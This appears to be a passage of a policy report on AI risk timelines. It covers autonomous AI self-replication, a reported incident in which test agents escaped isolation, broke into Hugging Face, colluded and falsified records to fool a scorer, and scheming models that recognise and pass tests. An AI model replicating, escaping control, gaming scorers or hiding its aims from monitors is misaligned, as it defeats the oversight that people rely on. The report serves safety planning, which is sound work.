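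Defenders who wait for attacks to appear in official reports would also lose time. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of vulnerabilities found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. The earlier statements may have concerned a broader class of attacks, but the rise had probably been under way for weeks before officials could describe it publicly.

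### Patching, old equipment and early access

Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so customers need to install it before attackers can build an exploit. ExploitBench measures much the same skill, since it gives the model both the flaw and the fix. Astra's success on recent vulnerabilities suggests that working exploits could appear very soon after a patch's release. On 1 December, in response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, to install patches within hours.

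AI also produces more patches to install. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These fixes are good for security in the long run, but they have to be installed on every machine that needs them. A company with automatic updates may do that overnight, while a hospital may first have to check that an update won't interrupt patient care.

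Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it likewise gives only approved security users a version that refuses fewer cyber requests, and continues to monitor them. During its own tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the vulnerabilities it found, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

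OpenAI is concerned about compromised accounts, because a thief who took over a trusted user's account would get that user's access. Strict vetting for the programme reduces this danger but keeps out defenders who might need the model. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work at launch. Early access helps most where people can act on what the model finds. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, partly because automated defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a defensive tool that sometimes shuts down the wrong machine is too risky for a hospital.

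Replacing old equipment has the longest lead time. Some of it no longer receives patches, so finding its flaws sooner doesn't get them fixed. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to years of buying "tech on the cheap", and forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By that forecast, a water company that needs three years to replace its control systems would finish at least a year after the attacks begin. It can disconnect the old systems from the internet and the office network much sooner.

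## AI systems that copy themselves and run outside human control

A company that finds one of its models doing harm can normally switch it off, because the model runs on computers that the company owns or rents. Autonomous replication would take that option away, because people would have to find and stop every copy. Hacking skill would help a system replicate, but the system would also need a steady supply of computers and some ability to stay hidden.

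### What replication requires

To copy itself, an AI system needs access to model weights and to computers powerful enough to run them. If it can't take over computers, it needs an income to rent them. Its copies have to keep operating when software fails or a supplier closes an account, and resist shutdown once people start looking for them.

To copy itself and keep running outside human control, an AI system needs several abilities, including installing itself on new machines, earning enough to pay for its own computing, and surviving attempts to remove it. A system that lacks any of them will fail, so the date when this threat becomes possible depends on the ability that arrives last. If models can already install themselves, will be able to pay for their computing in 6 months, and will be able to survive a determined clean-up in 20 months, then the threshold is 20 months away, and faster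 progress in earning money would not bring it closer. Each ability must also be reliable, because a system with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only about a third of the time.

A small open-weight model can avoid the hardest requirements, however, because it is easier to move and needs less hardware. The largest models are poorly suited to spreading over a network. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them thinks a model as powerful as Mythos can't currently replicate because it needs so much hardware.

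Some agents could spread without copying any weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy the files, but it depends more on outside services than one that runs on its own copy of the weights. A model could also start an unauthorised copy inside the company that built it, where the weights and chips are already in place.

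| Route | Weights | Computing power | Income | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large closed model leaves its developer | Must get past the developer's security | Data-centre chips | Needed, unless it steals computing power | Moving and running a huge model unnoticed |
| A small open-weight model spreads across insecure devices | Free to download | Taken from the devices' owners | Not needed | Completing every step reliably; surviving removal |
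| An agent copies only its text files | Not needed | Very little | Needed to pay for a model, unless it steals access | The model's provider can cut it off |
| A model runs unauthorised copies inside its developer | Already there | Already there | Not needed | Avoiding detection by staff and monitors |

Within a route, the slowest requirement sets the date. Across routes, the quickest route does:

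crossing date = earliest date, among all routes, on which models meet every requirement of that route

AI systems may first run outside human control on a network of hijacked household devices, because that is the easiest route, but a hidden copy of a leading model inside an AI company could be far more dangerous.

### From separate skills to complete copies

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, tested the skills needed for replication as separate tasks. Its results suggested that models at the time were not yet capable of replicating themselves. A study by Pan and colleagues that year used fewer but more complete scenarios and reported that models could copy themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the two studies and calls the evidence speculative and conflicting. Neither study showed a model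 sustaining itself through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

The models in the Pan study already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, made the task harder in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In its laboratory tests, a model had to break into the target machine before setting up a working copy of itself there.

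| Model | Success rate in Palisade's test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |

Palisade also showed a three-step chain of copies, in which a copy that one model had set up broke into another machine and made a working copy of its own. GPT-5.4's score measures only its skill at the task, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights and Palisade could not have let it copy them. Qwen3.6-27B's score is more worrying because the model did as well as GPT-5.4, anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

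A population of AI copies grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a 33% success rate, that takes more than three attempts per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. Real targets may be harder than Palisade's, and every failed attempt could alert a defender.

Household devices may be easier targets than company networks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with small models and internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The much larger GLM-5.2, also open-weight, could complete the whole process, as could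 stronger models.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That date is probably too early for replication in the real world. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed some security steps from the tests. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

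These results suggest that copying is the easier part of the problem. They provide much less evidence about whether copies could earn money or survive a serious attempt to remove them. Researchers can't easily test this, because a realistic test would have to let the copies deal with real customers, suppliers and investigators, which the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

### Whether a small escaped population would matter

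METR examined this danger in 2024 in a threat model it called rogue replication. One of METR's main doubts was whether a small number of escaped copies would matter. Companies run AI on a far larger scale. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of hacking tests. A few hundred copies on hijacked hardware would be a tiny share of the AI in use, and defenders could use better models against them.

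The population might not stay small. Zhou and Freeman think that replicators on household devices could double in number every few days. If the doubling time were five days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become 100,000 in about 83 days. With removals, the population after t days is roughly

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where N₀ is the starting number, b is the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and d is the rate at which defenders remove them. A five-day doubling time without removals means that b is about 0.14 per day. The population then shrinks if the average copy survives for less than about seven days. A cloud company could suspend a suspicious customer well within that time, but the owner of a television box that still plays films has no reason to look for a problem.

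One forecast of this kind of growth was too early. In a rogue-replication version of the scenario *AI 2027*, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of capable open-weight models, and reach about 100,000 copies by November. About 70% of them are trying to earn money and 3% have destructive aims. In October, Zhou and Freeman still described replication by small models as months away. If their forecast is right, the scenario's start date was less than a year too early.

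The copies' capability may matter more than their number. *Personality self-replicators* expects its text-file agents to cause harm similar to that of computer viruses and doesn't consider them a likely existential threat. But it warns that the problem could escalate quickly, because copies that happen to spread better will leave more descendants. A surviving population could also switch to a better model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a stronger model leaks in 2027, replaces most of the existing rogue AIs and raises their number to about a million.

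METR's doubt is therefore reasonable for weak models but less reasonable for strong ones. In July, about 700 agents were enough to break into a well-known technology company, though they ran on a leading laboratory's hardware.

### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in a hacking test escaped the environment meant to isolate them, then broke into Hugging Face. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

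The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its models until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion, following an alert about its own systems.

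According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one machine there, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents used four accounts on other services, one of them to store data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

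Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than trying to escape or survive.

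The incident showed that agents could gain unauthorised access to other organisations' computers and keep a project going when conditions changed. On the day OpenAI finished rebuilding a system that agents had used to exchange messages, other agents set up a new message board on it. On 19 July, a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access, so work could outlast the agents that began it.

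OpenAI's account mentions no copying of model weights. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers to run and did not need an income. Many disappeared on 12 July when their test runs ended, and the attack tapered off, whereas a copy running independently would have continued.

There is little evidence about resistance to shutdown. Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this to mislead the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Falsifying records could also help a model avoid detection, but these agents discussed their plans openly in text that staff could read.

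### Should replication have its own threshold?

In April 2025, OpenAI decided to study replication without setting a threshold for it, because the danger did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria and the company was still developing tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for replication either. Holding off on a threshold was defensible given the early evidence.

One objection to a separate threshold for replication is that it would duplicate existing ones. A large model that can escape its developer probably has strong hacking skills, which already trigger requirements for weight security and monitoring. Replication also combines so many abilities that a company could put a lot of effort into measuring something that never occurs in full. And a threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic would not cover small open-weight models from other developers, which may replicate first.

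Hacking thresholds only partly cover self-replication, though. OpenAI's High and Critical levels concern attacks on hardened targets, while a replicator could spread through badly protected devices. A company could release a small open-weight model that stays below the danger threshold on every test for serious cyberattack but can still copy itself. Self-copying can already be measured, as the rise in Palisade's scores shows, and a developer can't reverse an escape once copies are running elsewhere.

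These arguments favour a separate threshold. A model should reach it only if it can complete the whole process, since one that can install a copy but can't keep it running is much less dangerous. Success at most parts of the process could serve as an early warning. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release. For models used inside a company, the test should measure whether they can run unauthorised copies there without being noticed, because that route skips most of the other requirements.

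### When the safeguards are due

Several safeguards, each covering a different part of the problem, have to work before models can meet all the requirements for copying themselves and running outside human control. Weight security has the earliest deadline because it can't help once a copy is outside the company's systems. It also has to stop the model itself from copying the weights out, and the model may work inside those systems every day.

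A company can't secure copies it has lost track of. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the incident and locked down their weights. Six days later it found another version still running. Staff need to have a register of every stored and running copy before an emergency starts.

Customer checks by companies that rent out computing power would make it harder for an escaped system to pose as an ordinary customer, though they would not stop it from running on hijacked television boxes. Most of the industry would need these checks in place before models can earn enough to rent machines, because one provider's checks would achieve little if others had none. This kind of coordination usually takes longer than building a feature into a product.

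Incident response has to be faster than copying. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' first internet access on 8 July to connect its models with the attack. A population of agents that doubled every five days would have grown about fivefold in that time. OpenAI also had earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff then decided the test could continue.

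OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. This could stop an unauthorised copy on the company's own computers but not one on somebody else's. The bill's reporting duty also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the July incident began during such a test.

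OpenAI had no plan to release the main model in that incident, so safeguards due at public release would never have been required for it. Internal models may also be the closest to copying themselves. Robert Wiblin, summarising a 2026 METR report on unreleased models, says they can start small rogue deployments inside AI companies. He attributes the motive to training that rewards models for pursuing a solution by any means available.

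Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in a personal capacity in late August. In it, she predicted that leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thinks such a deployment could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. This is one person's judgement, and the agents she studied were not trying to stay hidden from people. But if she is right about the date, a company that needs a year to rebuild its internal security should have started in February 2026.

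The deadline for securing household devices is also close, and nobody can fully meet it. Manufacturers can secure new products, but many cheap devices already in homes will never receive an update. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". In that world, internet providers and security agencies would have to keep finding and removing copies for years, much as they do with ordinary malware.

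## Scheming by misaligned AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, so investigators could work out what the agents were trying to do. A scheming AI system, which hides its aims from its developers, would leave a less reliable record. Developers' tests for whether a model is dangerous could also give the wrong result.

### The argument for expecting it

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" more narrowly, to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AI systems. A model that flatters its raters only to get a high score may be deceptive, but it isn't a schemer in this sense because it isn't using the score to gain power later.

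A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. If each training task lasts an hour, wanting to influence what happens next year is such a goal. The model also needs situational awareness, meaning that it understands how developers are training it. Finally, it must expect that behaving well now will bring it more power than pursuing its goal openly, perhaps because developers would retrain a model that revealed its aims.

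A model that wants to be helpful and honest will do well in training, but so will a model with almost any long-term goal if it has concluded that doing well is the way to gain power. Carlsmith worries mainly that few goals lead directly to good performance, while a very wide variety lead to it through scheming. Training adjusts a model according to its performance, which may be the same whether or not the model is scheming.

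He describes two ways a schemer could arise. A model might pick up a long-term goal by accident, while the goal doesn't hurt its scores, and later realise that scoring well in training would serve that goal. Or, once a model understands its situation, training might turn it into a schemer because that is the easiest change that raises its scores.

Carlsmith personally estimates a chance of about 25% that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later, whether or not it would succeed. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. He thinks the risk grows as models become more powerful.

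### Reasons to doubt it

Waiting might not work for a model that plays along to protect its goal, because further training could still change that goal. A related objection, which Carlsmith first heard from Katja Grace, is that a model playing along behaves the same way whatever its long-term goal is, so nothing in training keeps that goal fixed. Even if the goal survived, the model's chance of gaining power might be too small to justify the effort.

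Other accounts of scheming avoid this problem. AI systems might cooperate despite having different goals, or have such similar goals that it hardly matters which system survives. Carlsmith finds several of these accounts more speculative. Some also require the AI to have rather specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead to scheming.

Scheming also takes effort. The model has to work out that the present task serves its distant goal, and it has to look for opportunities to act. A model that just wants to do the task can skip all this, so training may favour it. Carlsmith guesses that this extra effort outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals. Because training selects strongly among goals, counting the goals that could lead to scheming can give a misleading idea of how likely scheming is.

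Later evidence weakens the point about effort. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. In one of its test scenarios, this reasoning became steadily more common during training while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Thinking about a grader is very different from planning to gain power, but the finding suggests that additional reasoning of this sort can require little extra effort. Whether a goal would survive training is harder to settle, because researchers can't yet observe a model's goals directly.

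Developers have reason to prepare even if they find these objections fairly convincing. A probability well below 25% would still be high for a failure that could make people lose control of AI. As Carlsmith notes, a model that optimises only for its present score may also fake good behaviour, so many of the same safeguards would be useful even if he is wrong about schemers.

### When tests stop being trustworthy

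A developer worried about weapons or hacking can track a model's test scores and prepare as they approach a threshold. But a scheming model that recognised a test of its aims would behave well in it, so a good result would no longer be reassuring. Safety work on scheming is therefore due before models can reliably recognise and pass such tests, which may be long before they can cause serious harm.

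The value of a test depends on how often a schemer would pass it. If p is the probability of scheming before the test, s is the chance that a schemer passes and h is the chance that an honest model passes, then after a pass

P(scheming) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)h)

Suppose p is 25% and an honest model passes 95% of the time.

| Chance that a schemer passes | Probability of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|
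| 20% | 7% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 95% | 25% |

In the last row, the model has passed the test, but the test is worthless. The test's value declines gradually, and developers can't see this in the results because they don't know s. They can estimate s by deliberately training models with hidden aims and checking whether the tests catch them, but a model trained for an experiment may differ from one that started scheming on its own.

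The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar objection in 2025. OpenAI's framework seemed to accept good behaviour in tests, or by earlier models, as sufficient evidence of alignment. The critique argued that behavioural tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. Such tests can also miss rare events. If a model takes a harmful action once in 100,000 tasks on average, a test of 54,000 tasks has a 58% chance of missing it.

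Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read this chain of thought for signs of scheming. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, which might reveal aims that its behaviour doesn't. Researchers need to test both methods on cases where they already know whether the model is scheming. Wiblin describes a limited period for this, when models are capable enough for researchers to study scheming but can't yet hide it completely. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

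A scheming model might also deliberately underperform on tests of its hacking or biology skills. If a developer's tests can't detect hidden aims, the developer has less reason to trust its estimates of when models will cross the capability thresholds for those other threats.

### The hiding date and the damage date

Planners need to estimate when a model will become able to conceal its aims from its developer's tests, and when it will become able to do serious harm in pursuit of those aims.

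If models can hide their aims before they can do serious damage, they pass their tests and nothing terrible happens for a while. By the time models can hide their aims, developers need ways to detect those aims without relying on the model's behaviour, because they can best check such methods on models that still reveal their aims. They also need to know which training methods change a model's aims. Containment measures, such as isolation, limits on access and monitoring, can come later and can stop a model from doing damage even if its alignment training has failed.

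If models become able to cause damage before they can hide bad aims from tests, containment is urgent. Developers also have to test each model before giving it access to important systems, and be willing to withhold that access if the tests reveal bad aims. Researchers have more time to work out how to detect hidden aims.

Suppose a detection method takes 12 months to develop and check, containment takes 9 months to build, and the planner allows no margin.

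| Order | Hiding date | Damage date | Latest start for detection | Latest start for containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding first | Month 10 | Month 20 | 2 months ago | Month 11 |
| Damage first | Month 20 | Month 10 | Month 8 | Month 1 |

A planner who doesn't know the order has to use the earlier start date in each column. On those dates, the detection research is already overdue and work on containment must begin in one month.

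Some preventive work has to be done before either date. Carlsmith suggests more intensive adversarial training before a model becomes aware of its situation. In this training, developers look for cases where the model misbehaves and train it to behave well in them. Until the model is aware of its situation, it lacks the information it would need to fake good behaviour to protect a harmful long-term goal, so training penalises such a goal whenever it lowers the model's score. Developers therefore need to have this method ready when the training run starts.

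Models may already be able to do serious damage by hacking, since GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold in that area in September 2026. It is harder to say when models become able to hide their scheming. The best evidence comes from attempts to train models not to scheme and from studies of how often models notice they are being tested.

### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, September 2025) reports that they found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Covert action is a much broader category than scheming as Carlsmith defines it, since a model can hide a mistake without any plan to gain power.

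The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They require the model to report violations, to assume that a doubtful action is forbidden, and to refuse and alert people if it can't comply. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from general principles would behave well in unfamiliar situations.

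To check this, different researchers built the tests independently, using other methods. There were 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios.

| Measure | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, but o3's rate was still one in 250, and some of the remaining failures were serious. Deception in the more realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two reductions differently and doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

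Some of the thirtyfold improvement may come from models behaving better when they think someone is testing them. After the training, the models more often recognised that they were in an evaluation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this awareness from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added it.

OpenAI also points out that training could either remove scheming or teach a model to conceal it better, and test scores would improve equally in both cases. The researchers tried to determine which had happened by reading the models' reasoning, so their conclusions depend on that reasoning being honest. They concluded that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people can't read.

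The study is good evidence that training can greatly reduce covert behaviour under test conditions, but weaker evidence that the training changed the models' aims. In 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that its released models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. It thought they had few opportunities to do so, but expected both the opportunities and the danger to grow.

### Awareness of tests in newer models

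OpenAI traced some of this awareness to ordinary training. During a stage meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. More recent training runs showed similar increases in reasoning about grading and oversight.

These results suggest that making models more capable can bring the hiding date closer as a side effect, even without anti-scheming training. However, a model that mentions a test is not necessarily concealing an aim, and OpenAI stresses that such reasoning does no harm by itself. In the samples of real use it reviewed, OpenAI found this reasoning in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

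OpenAI also compared o3 at the end of the ability training with the version it released, which had since gone through alignment training.

| Scenario | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model is under pressure to falsify records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
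| The model can't complete its coding task but could claim that it has | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

OpenAI doesn't know whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The released model behaved worse in the second scenario, which suggests that training can fix behavior in one situation without making the model generally inclined to behave well.

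The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor.

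One of these findings weakens the other, because a model is flagged only if it misbehaves and something detects it. If detection fell from 80% to 40%, the number of flags would halve even if behaviour stayed the same. Astra's behaviour probably did improve, since it also did much better than Sol in the test that left a tempting target within reach, which measured the harmful action itself. OpenAI notes that its evidence on monitoring came largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. Astra may well have better aims than Sol, but OpenAI is less able to check whether it does.

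OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour now covers all external use in which Astra operates tools, and it takes significant computing power. The company wants to keep written reasoning useful for oversight, but says it also needs ways to audit alignment without relying on that reasoning.

### Google DeepMind's reasoning levels

In early 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended a framework that had mainly covered misuse to the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. Its trigger for this risk is instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model without enough of this ability can't scheme effectively, whatever its goals, so the trigger is meant to come before those goals matter.

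Version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, had two levels. A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it understood its situation and could get past basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For Level 1, the company suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal use. At Level 2, the company couldn't detect or rule out the danger even with such monitoring. It proposed no safeguard for that level and said it was researching the problem.

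Level 2 nearly defines the hiding date for a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning. The safeguard was still a research problem, so nobody could confidently estimate how long it would take to develop. A cautious planner would have started that research immediately.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and removed Level 2. Level 1 is stronger than before, when both levels were only illustrative and the company had no criteria for accepting the risk. Once a model reaches Level 1, the company must now review the risk periodically, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use, such as having a model build security systems. But the framework no longer marks the point at which monitoring stops being enough.

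Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for serious misalignment. That is sensible while tests can reveal a model's propensities, but after the hiding date, a schemer could distort the evidence behind that judgment. The framework requires a safety case, a fuller argument, only when a model reaches a critical level, which here means one of the levels for automated AI research.

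### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea earlier, during training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, is the stage in which o3 became more aware of tests, so a review before release could come after the hiding date. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

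According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, documentation under OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Training should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time.

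A colleague who didn't write the safety case then writes a dissent report, pointing out any weaknesses in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

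These are stronger checks than a single test before release, although OpenAI was still putting them into practice and its own leaders make the decision. The alignment part of the argument is only as good as the evidence about the model's aims. Containment doesn't need that evidence, so the argument should rely more on containment as tests become less trustworthy. Relying on containment is demanding for a model like Astra, which could defeat some software resembling OpenAI's own.

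Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing of the final version shortly before release is too late for risks that arise during internal use. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

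- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the others, because finding no subversion attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence if the reasoning behind them were undetectable. Apollo may therefore learn more about the hiding date from this claim than from a clean record on the other three.

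Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study.

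OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). That would tie the deadline to the loss of reliable oversight, which is the right event for this threat. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

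## Automated AI research

The deadlines worked out so far assume that AI keeps improving at a fairly steady pace. AI systems that can do AI research might speed up that improvement greatly. This would shorten the time between one threshold and the next, even though the research does no damage by itself. OpenAI tracks this capability because new risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to identify and deal with them.

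### How a speed-up shortens deadlines

Two thresholds that are G months apart at today's pace of AI progress would be G/k months apart if AI started to improve k times as fast. At five times the pace, a 12-month gap shrinks to 2.4 months.

AI can also speed up some of the work on a safeguard, such as writing software and analysing data. Other work takes as long as before: builders have to construct secure facilities, legislatures have to pass laws, and researchers running human trials have to wait for results. If F is the number of months of work that can't go faster and C is the number that can, then

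lead time = F + C/k

If a safeguard takes 9 months to build and 6 of those months can't be shortened, doing the rest of the work five times as fast still leaves a total of 6 + 3/5 = 6.6 months. In the table below, a team starts building this safeguard when a model crosses the first threshold and has to finish by the time a model crosses the second. The speed-up begins on the day the team starts.

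| Pace of AI progress | Months between thresholds | Months to build the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 | 9 | 3 months early |
| 1.5 times | 8 | 8 | Just in time |
| 2 times | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 months late |
| 5 times | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 months late |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 months late |

The team is late at any pace above (G − C)/F, which is 1.5 here. A modest acceleration therefore uses up three months of slack, and no amount of AI help can bring the lead time below six months.

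If the pace increases fivefold, the team must start before the speed-up to be ready in time. With three months of design followed by six of construction, it must begin design 6.6 months before the speed-up and construction 3.6 months before. The team would therefore finish the design before the faster AI could help with it. At today's pace, it could start three months after the first threshold, so the faster pace moves the latest start date 9.6 months earlier.

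Faster progress also means that models change more between checks made on a fixed schedule. Anthropic plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If progress were five times faster, models would improve as much between reports as they do in 15 to 30 months at today's pace.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds by how much AI helps with research, but measure that help differently. The OpenAI entries below come from its 2025 framework, and the Anthropic entry comes from its February 2026 policy, which the company has since clarified.

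| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What the company requires or plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the High standard |
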